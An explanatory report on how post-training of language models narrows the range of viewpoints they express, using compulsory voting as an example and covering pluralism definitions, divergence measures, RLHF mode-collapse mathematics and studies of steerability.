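# Instruction-Following, Suppressed Viewpoints and Pluralistic Language Models

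## How models learn to follow instructions, and what it means to suppress a viewpoint

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. This training makes the models much more useful, but it can also narrow the range of opinions they express on contested questions. A model that follows a prompt or rule too literally can also leave out views that many people hold. Alignment means making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment is the part of that work that accounts for differences between people's values.

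Whether voting should be compulsory is a convenient example of a contested question because pollsters have measured the disagreement. About 13% of the world's democracies have compulsory voting, according to *Is it time for compulsory voting in NZ?*, an article from the New Zealand university AUT. Pew Research Center found that 20% of US respondents would require every citizen to vote in national elections, while 78% would let citizens decide for themselves (*Public Supports Aim of Making It ‘Easy’ for All Citizens to Vote*). YouGov found Britons almost evenly divided, with 45% for compulsory voting and 42% against. Research Co. found that more than half of British Columbians favour it (*British Columbians Back Mandatory Voting and Spring Ballots*, 2025).

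The wording of the question matters too. Pew Research Center's *Many Western Europeans think mandatory voting is important, but Americans are split* (2021) reports a much more even split among Americans than the 20% above. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, or people may answer differently when asked to choose between requiring citizens to vote and leaving it up to them. Either way, we can only say how common a view is for a particular population and question.

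### From predicting text to following instructions

In pretraining, an algorithm feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts the model to give higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A pretrained model is one that has completed this stage but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

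Suppose that many people in the training text reply to the question about compulsory voting, and that a share *q* of them say yes and the rest say no. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its average penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If 30% of the replies in the text say yes, training pushes the model towards saying yes 30% of the time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper that set out a research programme for pluralistic alignment, point to this property as the reason why a pretrained model may track the opinions of internet users. They treat the match as approximate, since a model can overfit its training text and the wording around a question can hint at the answer. The people who write on the internet are also not a sample of any electorate.

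A pretrained model makes a poor assistant. Given only a question, it may continue with another question or the rest of an imaginary comment thread, since both are plausible text. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, producing an instruction-tuned model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses, and train the model to predict the responses. The objective is the same as in pretraining but the text is different, so the model moves towards the mix of answers in the demonstrations. If most demonstrations on political questions decline to take a side, the model will tend to do the same when asked about compulsory voting.

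Preference optimisation normally follows. People, or a model used in their place, compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to give responses scores that predict these judgements. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

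Neither method trains a model to give each answer as often as people give it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a response against compulsory voting to one in favour. The response against gets the higher score, so a model that maximises the score will give it every time, not 60% of the time, except to the extent that the penalty for drift prevents this. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a lecture at Stanford, gives the example of a request for a random number. Annotators think 7 seems the most random, and post-trained models almost always pick it.

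How much each stage changes a model's opinions depends heavily on the data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) questioned models on topics such as immigration at many points during post-training, and had GPT-4o classify each response as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, hardly became more neutral and moved towards support by 0.15. Preference optimisation on a standard dataset then changed rather little, because the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same stances. It did reshape the model's opinions when the researchers built pairs with clearly opposed stances. Their models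 had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial assistants, but the experiment is a good reason not to attribute every shift in opinion after post-training to RLHF.

### What a critic may mean by a missing view

The complaint that a model leaves out a view can refer to quite different faults. One is default collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt asks for none in particular. If a model argues against compulsory voting in every one of 60 fresh conversations, support for compulsory voting, the opinion of one American in five, has probably dropped out of its unprompted answers. Fewer repetitions would be weaker evidence, because a model that gives a view 5% of the time has a 36% chance of omitting it from all of 20 answers and about a 5% chance of omitting it from all of 60.

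A critic may instead mean that users cannot get the view when they ask for it. For example, a user asks for the case for compulsory voting as a committed supporter would make it, and gets a lukewarm summary with objections attached. This is a failure of in-context steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts a perspective, or matches a pattern of answers, specified in the prompt. A model can show default collapse and still be perfectly steerable, in which case the view is available only to users who already know it exists and think to ask for it.

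Finally, a rule may forbid the answer. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, add a filter, or write the rule into the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message). In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, an essay in the magazine Reboot, Wang and Göksel quote a line that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's system prompt before the 2024 US presidential election, instructing it to refuse general requests about voting and election procedures. The line's examples were practical, such as registration and polling places, but a model that applied it broadly could also refuse a question about compulsory voting.

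*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 study of moderation and censorship practices, distinguishes "hard censorship", in which the model refuses to answer, from "soft censorship", in which it answers but leaves out selected facts. For example, an answer that gives the turnout argument for compulsory voting but omits the objection from personal freedom would be soft censorship.

The range of views a model expresses also depends on whether one looks at a single response or at many. People writing on the internet seldom set out every side of a question, so a pretrained model will usually take one side in one response and another side in the next. An instruction-tuned model may instead produce the same balanced survey each time, so that both views of compulsory voting appear in every response but the responses no longer vary. Sorensen reports in his lecture that current post-training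 increases the range of views within a response and often makes the spread of answers less like that of a human population.

### Two definitions of censorship

Writers on language models define censorship so differently that they can agree on the facts and still appear to contradict each other. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use the word narrowly, for "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". Their definition follows research on authoritarian states, where governments now leave most enforcement to companies. It also distinguishes state intervention from the biases a model picks up from the society that produced its training text. China's 2023 measures on generative AI fit the definition closely. They require models to uphold "core socialist values" and providers to pass a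 security assessment before releasing a service to the public.

The narrow definition is hard to apply because it identifies censorship by its cause, which outsiders can rarely observe. Pan and Xu measure refusals, short responses and inaccurate responses, all of which can have other causes. They state that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the differences they found.

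Wang and Göksel argue that all AI alignment is censorship, by which they mean that a state or a company deliberately keeps some content out of a system that people use to get information. Their main technical reason is that filtering the training data, post-training and system prompts work the same way whether the unwanted content is a recipe for a weapon or a criticism of the government, so whoever controls these tools can use them for either purpose. They also make the political argument that the word "alignment" sounds wholly good and shields developers, and the states that pressure them, from scrutiny. They grant that censorship is not always objectionable.

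Other researchers take intermediate positions. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, a 2025 paper on refusals, counts a refusal as censorship only if it stems from the political sensitivity of the request, which excludes safety refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, defines censorship more broadly, as the suppression of content deemed objectionable, harmful or politically sensitive, and includes vague and evasive answers.

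The point about shared tools is correct, but even with the broad definition it does not support the claim in the essay's title. The definition requires intent, and post-training can remove views unintentionally. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three pretrained models on answers to survey questions, varying the share of answers that reflected one demographic group's majority opinion from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the more common opinion more strongly than the training data did, under all five sequences of training methods tested. This effect largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. A developer who collected such a mixture by accident would have suppressed part of the minority's opinion without deciding to exclude anything.

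Viewpoint suppression and censorship therefore have separate meanings in this report. Viewpoint suppression is the systematic loss of a view from a model's answers, whether or not anyone intended it. Censorship is the deliberate exclusion of content by someone with authority over the model, such as a government, a developer or a business that deploys it. Some writers call all viewpoint suppression censorship, and this is noted where their findings are reported.

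Viewpoint suppression seldom affects all groups equally. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% of Hispanic and 32% of Black Americans favoured mandatory voting, compared with 14% of white Americans. A model that never voiced support for it would therefore omit the views of a larger share of Hispanic and Black Americans than of white Americans.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic, each with its uses. The sample answers below show how much responses to the same question differ among the three.

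- Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. "Supporters say that compulsory voting raises turnout and gives governments a stronger mandate. Opponents say that voting is a right which nobody should have to exercise, and that reluctant voters are not engaged voters. A middle course is to make registration compulsory and leave the vote itself voluntary."
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully giving the answer that follows from a requested value, group or perspective. To a user who asks for the view of someone who puts individual liberty first: "No. Staying at home on election day is a choice, and the state has no business fining people for it."
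- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a named population gives it. With the US public of the first Pew survey as that population, a response might be simply "No, citizens should decide for themselves." About 78 in 100 conversations would produce that answer, and about 20 would produce "Yes, every citizen should have to vote."

The first kind is named after the Overton window, which in political science means the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In work on language models, the window is the set of all reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. For distributional pluralism, the reference population is the group of people whose answers the model should match.

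A model cannot always satisfy all three definitions at once. The bare "No" is a correct draw from the American distribution, but it fails Overton pluralism. If the model instead gives the balanced survey of views in all 100 conversations, its answers don't match those of any population that answered yes or no.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

To judge distributional pluralism, one needs a number for how far a model's distribution of answers lies from the population's. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write *P* for the population's distribution, *Q* for the model's, and *M* for the average of the two. The divergence is

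½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2 the distance cannot exceed 1, which it reaches when the two sides have no answer in common. With natural logarithms the ceiling is about 0.83, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same base.

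For a population in which 20% say yes to compulsory voting and 80% say no, the base-2 distances are as follows.

| How often the model says yes | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.27 |
| never | 0.33 |
| always | 0.78 |

The distance doesn't show which views a model gives too often or too rarely. A model that gives the minority view half the time is almost as far from this population as a model that never gives it, though only the second has suppressed anything. To find out which view is missing, a reader has to compare the two distributions directly.

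Sorensen and colleagues used the distance to compare several models' answers to international opinion surveys with people's answers. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from the US public was 0.37 after pretraining and 0.53 after post-training. They measured a distance of 0.26 between the Japanese and American publics, so even the pretrained model was further from the US public than the Japanese public was.

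## How preference training shrinks the range of views a model gives unprompted

The objective of preference optimisation helps explain why post-training moved Llama 2's answers further from those of the American public. RLHF can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers, even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly and training penalises drift from the original model.

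### What the reward objective aims at

Write π₀ for the model before preference optimisation, usually the one that SFT produced, and π for the model in training. The reward model gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*). RLHF looks for the π that maximises

(average of *r* under π) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average under π of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves away from π₀, so it serves as the penalty for drift. A larger β weakens the penalty. Many papers use β for the weight on the penalty itself, so a small β in those papers corresponds to a large β here.

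The best possible π is the target distribution

*T*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. The objective can be rewritten as (1/β) log *Z* − (1/β) KL(π ‖ *T*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals *T*. Training that reaches the optimum therefore multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β*r*) and rescales the results.

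Developers usually turn raters' choices into scores by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers response A to response B with probability exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the responses' scores. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer a response against compulsory voting to one in favour. The response against it then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5, and training multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.5 to the power β. The table shows the share of answers against compulsory voting after training, for three starting models.

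| β | Starting share 20% | Starting share 50% | Starting share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 5 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 10 | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |

If the model gives the two responses equally often before training, β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. At β = 10, the model supports compulsory voting in only 1.7% of its answers, although 40% of raters preferred that response. Splits of this size are common. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from earlier projects that used trained labellers.

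The penalty offers some protection. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every response some probability, the optimal trained model does too. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on one or a few kinds of response. This holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, and nearly every user would still not see a view that appears in 0.4% of answers.

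The calculation also treats each view as a single response, although a model can word a view in many ways. This makes no difference if every wording of a view has the same score. Otherwise, the view's multiplier is the average of exp(β*r*) over its wordings, weighted by how often the starting model uses them, and at high β the best-scoring wordings dominate that average. Raters who care only about style can therefore make one view more common relative to another if the starting model argues it more fluently.

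### Rival accounts of the cause

Xiao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the starting model. At β = 1, the target matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model gives both responses equal probability, as in the middle column of the table. If the starting model gives one response almost no probability, the trained model will too, largely regardless of the raters' preferences. They call this extreme case preference collapse. It can happen even with a perfect reward model, and replacing the KL divergence with another member of the same mathematical family does not prevent it.

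Xiao and colleagues measured how strongly starting models favor one response over another, using pairs of responses generated with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model's relative probability for one response in a pair was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is limited evidence about views, because two responses that express the same opinion at different lengths can differ enormously in probability. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so it tends to fall exponentially with length, which Xiao and colleagues suggest is a likely reason for the pattern.

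They also tested their diagnosis by removing the starting model from the formula. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across responses, which makes the optimum proportional to exp(*r*). In the compulsory-voting example, the model would then split 60–40 whatever the starting model's split. Applied to all possible text, the method failed on OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token of the output is, rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model trained on sensible responses scores them unreliably. A second version restricted the bonus to responses that were plausible under the starting model. It reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, so the starting model seems to be part of the problem.

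Another fault is that the reward model fits one score per response, although raters may disagree for systematic reasons. Sorensen and colleagues object that this treats human variation as noise, and cite a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that RLHF underweights outliers. Suppose 60% of raters rank the response against compulsory voting first, a compromise second and the response in favour last, while the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry model scores the compromise about 0.27 below the response against compulsory voting and 0.27 above the response in favour. At β = 10, a model that initially gave all three equally often would, after training, argue against compulsory voting in 93% of its answers, offer the compromise in 6% and support compulsory voting, the first choice of 40% of raters, in 0.4%.

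GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself causes collapse. Under common settings, they say, the objective's target distribution has a single peak, so successful training produces collapse. Probability changes exponentially with reward, so when the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak (one of their examples uses a weight of 0.001), a small difference in reward can produce a very large difference in probability. When two responses earn the same reward, as often happens with answers that a program can check, training leaves their ratio where the starting model had it, and changing the penalty's weight doesn't help the rarer one. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, they report restoring diversity without losing quality by raising the rewards of good responses that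 the starting model seldom gives.

Their title is slightly overstated, because the outcome depends on the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs a reward under which the same objective recovers a two-peaked target exactly. That reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the desired probability to the starting probability. To move a model from an 80–20 split to 60–40, a developer would therefore have to give the minority response the higher score. Ordinary ratings instead give the higher score to the majority response, because most raters prefer it.

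Two other papers propose different causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, with the KL term only holding it back. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the order of the two distributions in the divergence. When a model cannot match *T* exactly, KL(π ‖ *T*) penalises it little for missing one of *T*'s peaks but heavily for producing responses that *T* rarely gives. The forward KL, KL(*T* ‖ π), would penalise the missed peak heavily. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' warning that forward KL does not solve the problem, because they are discussing a different change, in which the developer reverses the order in the penalty for drift and so alters the target.

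Most of these accounts start from the same formula and disagree about which part of it to change. If all responses expressing the same view get the same score, the formula predicts how often each of two views will appear from their starting odds, the gap between their scores and β. However, it describes the end point of training, and developers may stop well before that. Researchers have to measure how much narrowing occurs and at which stage.

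### Where in post-training the variety disappears

Preference optimisation starts with any imbalance that SFT leaves in the model, so both stages need checking. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The checkpoints each have 7 billion parameters, and the study draws 16 responses from them to each prompt across 15 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to contested questions of value. Its main measure is the average distance between pairs of responses, after each response is converted into a vector that represents its meaning.

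The table shows how much diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

Think, which reasons step by step before answering, was trained in SFT on the output of only two other models. Instruct started SFT from Think's checkpoint but was trained on a broader mix of sources, and it recovered some of the lost diversity before DPO removed much of it again. The two versions ended with nearly the same diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines when diversity is lost and how sharply. They compared existing models rather than retraining one with a single factor changed, so they could show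 that data and diversity vary together but could not fully isolate the cause. The results are still evidence against any general claim that RLHF or DPO is the stage at which diversity disappears.

The losses in diversity were among the largest on questions of value. On PRISM, a dataset that Karouzos and colleagues use to test for a single perspective on contested topics, Think lost 78% of the pretrained model's diversity. Turning off its reasoning when it answered did not restore that diversity. An automatic classifier still found many contradictions between Think's responses on PRISM, and the researchers could not tell whether these reflected different stances or incoherence. Instruct's responses contradicted each other less. A diversity measure like this can show that responses have become more similar, but not which perspectives have been lost.

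RL-Zero received its reinforcement learning directly after pretraining and without any penalty for drift, which corresponds to an infinite β in the formula, yet it kept most of its diversity. This is possible because when many responses share the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, and the objective does not favour a narrower mixture than the one the model started with. RL-Zero's rewards came mostly from checkable tasks, such as mathematics, code and compliance with stated constraints. Such ties will rarely occur when raters compare answers on compulsory voting.

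### The measured gap between pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Early comparisons with survey data are mainly of historical interest because the models they used are now well out of date. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3 and Jurassic models with Pew's American respondents and found that the post-trained versions resembled the public less than the pretrained ones did. According to Xiao and colleagues, models in that study often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

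The 2024 comparison by Sorensen and colleagues, the source of the Llama 2 figures above, used a 120-question personality inventory and multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international surveys. They averaged the results over five prompts. For Gemma 7B, the Jensen-Shannon distance from US answers rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after. The only exception to the pattern was GPT-3 on the personality inventory, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. They urge caution about that result because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models and they could not confirm that the two they tested were the same model before and after post-training.

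Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and seven datasets in *Spectrum Tuning*, which proposes a remedy. They gave each model a description of the setting and a question, with no examples, and recorded the probability it assigned to each valid answer. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and computed their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human or known distribution. The results for three of the datasets are below, with the pretrained model's figure first and the instruction-tuned model's second.

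| Dataset | Gemma-3-12b | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094, 0.270 | 0.088, 0.274 | 0.108, 0.163 |
| Personality inventory | 0.126, 0.347 | 0.093, 0.405 | 0.087, 0.131 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071, 0.185 | 0.059, 0.198 | 0.124, 0.086 |

The instruction-tuned model was further from the target than the pretrained one in 20 of the 21 pairings of model and dataset. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on the urn task, although the paper describes the result as holding on all tasks. Because the result is consistent across models from three developers, it is much better evidence than the 2024 comparison. However, the rescaling makes the pretrained models look better than they are, because they put only about half of their probability on valid answers and their good scores reflect only that half.

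For the same reason, a developer cannot recover the lost variety just by deploying the pretrained model. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, pretrained models given only a task description produced valid outputs less than 20% of the time. Instruction-tuned models did so more than 70% of the time, but only about 5% of the valid outputs from the tuned Gemma and Qwen models were distinct.

The 2024 figures are distances and the 2025 figures are divergences, so they cannot be compared directly. Each distance is the square root of the corresponding divergence, which makes Gemma's post-training scores of 0.52 in 2024 and 0.270 in 2025 about the same. Even after conversion, the figures are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different prompts and target populations, and because the square root of an average divergence is not the average distance.

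The models in the 2025 comparison and in the Olmo study have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and none came out after 2025. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the pretrained versions, so outsiders cannot measure the same gap for them. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey, found highly uniform output in post-trained models across many families and sizes. This makes it less likely that the narrowing is peculiar to small models. But uniformity is a different measure from distance from a population, and the 2025 figures are not estimates for the assistants people use in 2026.

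### Fewer kinds of answer, but broader ones

Responses can become less varied without losing information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, 2024) suspected that post-training combines into one long response the information that a pretrained model spreads over several short ones. They asked the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters 434 questions on controversial topics, sampled five responses to each question, and had GPT-4 classify every response as yes, no, both or other.

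Most of the pretrained model's responses took one side. The chat model presented both sides far more often, and its five responses to a question were more likely to fall into the same category. The average vocabulary overlap between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 means identical sets of words. The responses also became about eleven times as long. In this report's terms, distributional pluralism fell and Overton pluralism rose.

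The reward formula predicts that one-sided answers will become rarer if raters prefer balanced ones. Suppose a starting model gives a balanced survey of compulsory voting 5% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the survey to either one-sided response. The trained model gives the survey in 78% of its answers at β = 5 and in 99.6% at β = 10. One-sided answers have then almost disappeared, although the survey still presents both arguments.

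Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. They compared pretrained responses with a chat response on 50 open-ended questions, and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each pretrained response was and how much of it the chat response covered. Pretrained responses with content missing from the chat response tended to be unhelpful; one example was a stray block of computer code. They found little evidence that post-training suppresses useful information, and no viewpoint that it systematically removed.

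A fall in diversity does not necessarily mean that a model is suppressing viewpoints. Think's answers on PRISM, for example, may have become less diverse partly because similar balanced surveys replaced different one-sided answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues found that the share of lost diversity due to removing errors varied by task. On one programming benchmark, less than 10% of the loss was reduced variety among correct answers, and the rest came from removing errors. On a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, 83% was reduced variety among correct answers. The same check cannot be applied to contested questions, because nobody can mark an opinion on compulsory voting as an error.

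The reassuring findings from Lake and colleagues are limited for the same reason. They judged helpfulness with GPT-4, itself a post-trained model, so if GPT-4 undervalues a view, it would rate that view as poor quality and count its disappearance as an improvement. The label "both" also does not show whether a response treated each side fairly, and a yes-or-no question leaves little room for a third position. They studied small models and English questions, and caution against relying on the results in high-stakes settings.

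These findings do not invalidate the survey comparisons either. A multiple-choice answer has no room for a balanced overview, and an instruction-tuned model that has to choose tends to put most of its probability on one option. The same model can therefore help someone who wants to hear the arguments but mislead a researcher who uses it to simulate an electorate. It can also fail an ordinary user who asks for a one-line answer, because one line is too short for the broad response that made up for the lost variety.

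### Following instructions or following a one-sided signal

Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks and which of several acceptable answers to give. The formula separates these two effects. Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence opinion on compulsory voting. If the reward depended only on compliance, a one-sentence yes and a one-sentence no would earn the same reward, so training would make off-topic rambling rarer but leave the odds of yes versus no unchanged from the starting model.

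An experiment on Olmo 3 comes close to this case. One RL-Zero model, rewarded only for following instructions, kept 99% of the pretrained model's diversity, compared with 88% for models rewarded for working code. The result fits the prediction but is not conclusive, because the model may have kept some of that diversity by learning less. RL-Zero models scored only about 49% on the benchmark of checkable instructions, against 79% for Think.

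Some of the narrowing seems to come with the role of assistant, before any preference training. Lake and colleagues made the pretrained Llama 2 act as an assistant without changing its parameters, by placing instructions and three sample exchanges in the prompt. The overlap between its responses rose from 0.17 to 0.23 on the controversial questions, about a third of the way to the chat model's 0.36, and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended questions, more than half of the way to the chat model's 0.34. However, the prompt was not neutral, since it asked for socially responsible answers and allowed the model to decline controversial topics. Longer responses also tend to share more words, regardless of the views in them.

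The choice of training data accounts for large differences between models that all follow instructions. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared US answers with those of the original LLaMA and two post-trained versions that follow instructions. The distance from US answers was 0.38 for the pretrained model, 0.41 for Alpaca and 0.52 for Tulu, so the increase was almost five times as large for Tulu as for Alpaca. The experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which training amplified whichever opinion was more common in the data, also suggests that the choice of data matters.

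A developer who finds that a view has disappeared from a model's responses should check the balance of views in the demonstrations and ratings before concluding that training a model to follow instructions necessarily narrows the range of views it gives. Balanced ratings may not be enough, because if the demonstrations have already tilted the model towards one view, scoring both views equally in preference optimisation will preserve the tilt.

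## Whether an instruction can bring back a view the model has stopped giving

A model that argues against compulsory voting by default can still serve supporters if it argues their side well when asked. A narrow default does much less harm if users can override it. Whether users can do so depends on the model's in-context steerability, which developers have to measure separately because default answers do not show it.

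There are good reasons to expect instruction-tuned models to be steerable. Their training rewards doing what the prompt asks, and Sorensen and colleagues note that such models, given only an instruction, have outperformed pretrained models that were also given worked examples. The reward formula also sets a separate optimum for each prompt, so rewarding a model for opposing compulsory voting in reply to a neutral question does not determine what it should do when a user asks for a supporter's case. However, the model answers both prompts with the same parameters, so training on one can change its answer to the other.

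### Training a model towards one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested for this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on deliberately one-sided data. Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions on which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism. In one question about uncertainty, a traveller can set an itinerary in advance or leave the plans open.

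For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to choose the action at one end, or pole, and another to choose the action at the opposite pole. This produced twelve copies of each model. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics, out of training and ran three tests on these held-out questions.

- In the default test, the prompt named no perspective.
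- In the steering test, the prompt described one pole as a principle and ordered the model to follow it even against its own recommendation. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both poles.
- In the recognition test, the prompt described a pole and asked which action matched it, without asking the model to adopt it. The model again had to be right for both poles.

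The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1, including a later repair. For the free-text rows, another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the trained or requested pole.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
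| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text, default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text, following instructions | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The default and free-text default scores before training are balanced because the researchers averaged over copies trained in opposite directions. The fall in steerability is more remarkable, because the fine-tuned copies still chose the trained action almost every time when the steering prompt stated that any answer inconsistent with the principle was wrong. The results were nearly the same for work and family questions, with steerability at 1%, so the models had learned something broader than the answers to particular questions.

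The loss was much smaller and slower in free text. When the researchers asked for the pole opposite the one the model was trained towards, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which still leans towards the requested view. After 48 updates, less than 4% of the way through training, multiple-choice steerability had dropped to 27%, while free-text answers to the same kind of request still scored 5.94. A developer who tested only multiple-choice questions would conclude that the opposing view had disappeared, although the model could still argue for it in its own words.

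### Stronger pressure and divided raters

The researchers also varied β, which is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, its default collapsed almost completely at every β they tried. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 but fell below 25% at β = 20. The run at β = 0.5 is the clearest evidence that a model's default can collapse while the model stays steerable, since it nearly always chose the trained pole unprompted but usually followed instructions to choose the other.

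The results for RLHF on Llama-3.1 are harder to interpret. Multiple-choice steerability declined during training at every β, and faster at larger values, where the penalty is weaker. Free-text steerability also fell with longer training, but the models under the weakest penalty were among the most steerable at the end, scoring 5.38 at β = 1,000 compared with 4.31 at β = 10. The multiple-choice figures are less reliable, because the final models put on average at most 41% of their probability on the two answer letters. Weaker regularisation clearly moved the default further, but the evidence that it also makes a model harder to steer comes from the multiple-choice tests.

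Disagreement in the training data did little to keep the minority's view in the models' default answers unless the split was nearly even. The researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the questions, and at β = 1,000 the models chose the majority's pole by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous data. Reversing 45% of the answers reduced this to 70%. The reward models trained on the 75–25 data favored the majority's answer on at least 83% of held-out questions, so much of the minority's preference was lost before the language model's training began.

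### Unable to identify a view, or unwilling to give it

Steering can fail because a model cannot identify the answer that fits the requested view, or because it can identify that answer but gives another. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. The recognition test was meant to separate them. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. In a smaller set, recognition succeeded even though steering failed, as one would expect from a "won't" failure.

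To test whether the link could be used to restore the missing view, they trained the one-sided Llama-3.1 models further on recognition questions alone, covering both poles. As the last column of the table shows, steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, while the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. In two of the twelve models, however, the default weakened considerably, to 74% and 35%. The result is attractive for developers because it suggests that restoring access to a view need not mean giving up a chosen default.

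It is less clear that the models had lost the ability to identify the opposing view. A model that guessed independently on the two halves of the recognition test would pass a quarter of the questions, but these models passed 11%. A score below chance suggests that they often picked the same action whichever principle the prompt described. They may have been choosing the trained option in any two-way choice, which would make them fail both tests without having lost any knowledge. The free-text results fit this explanation, as does the fact that the repair took only a few updates.

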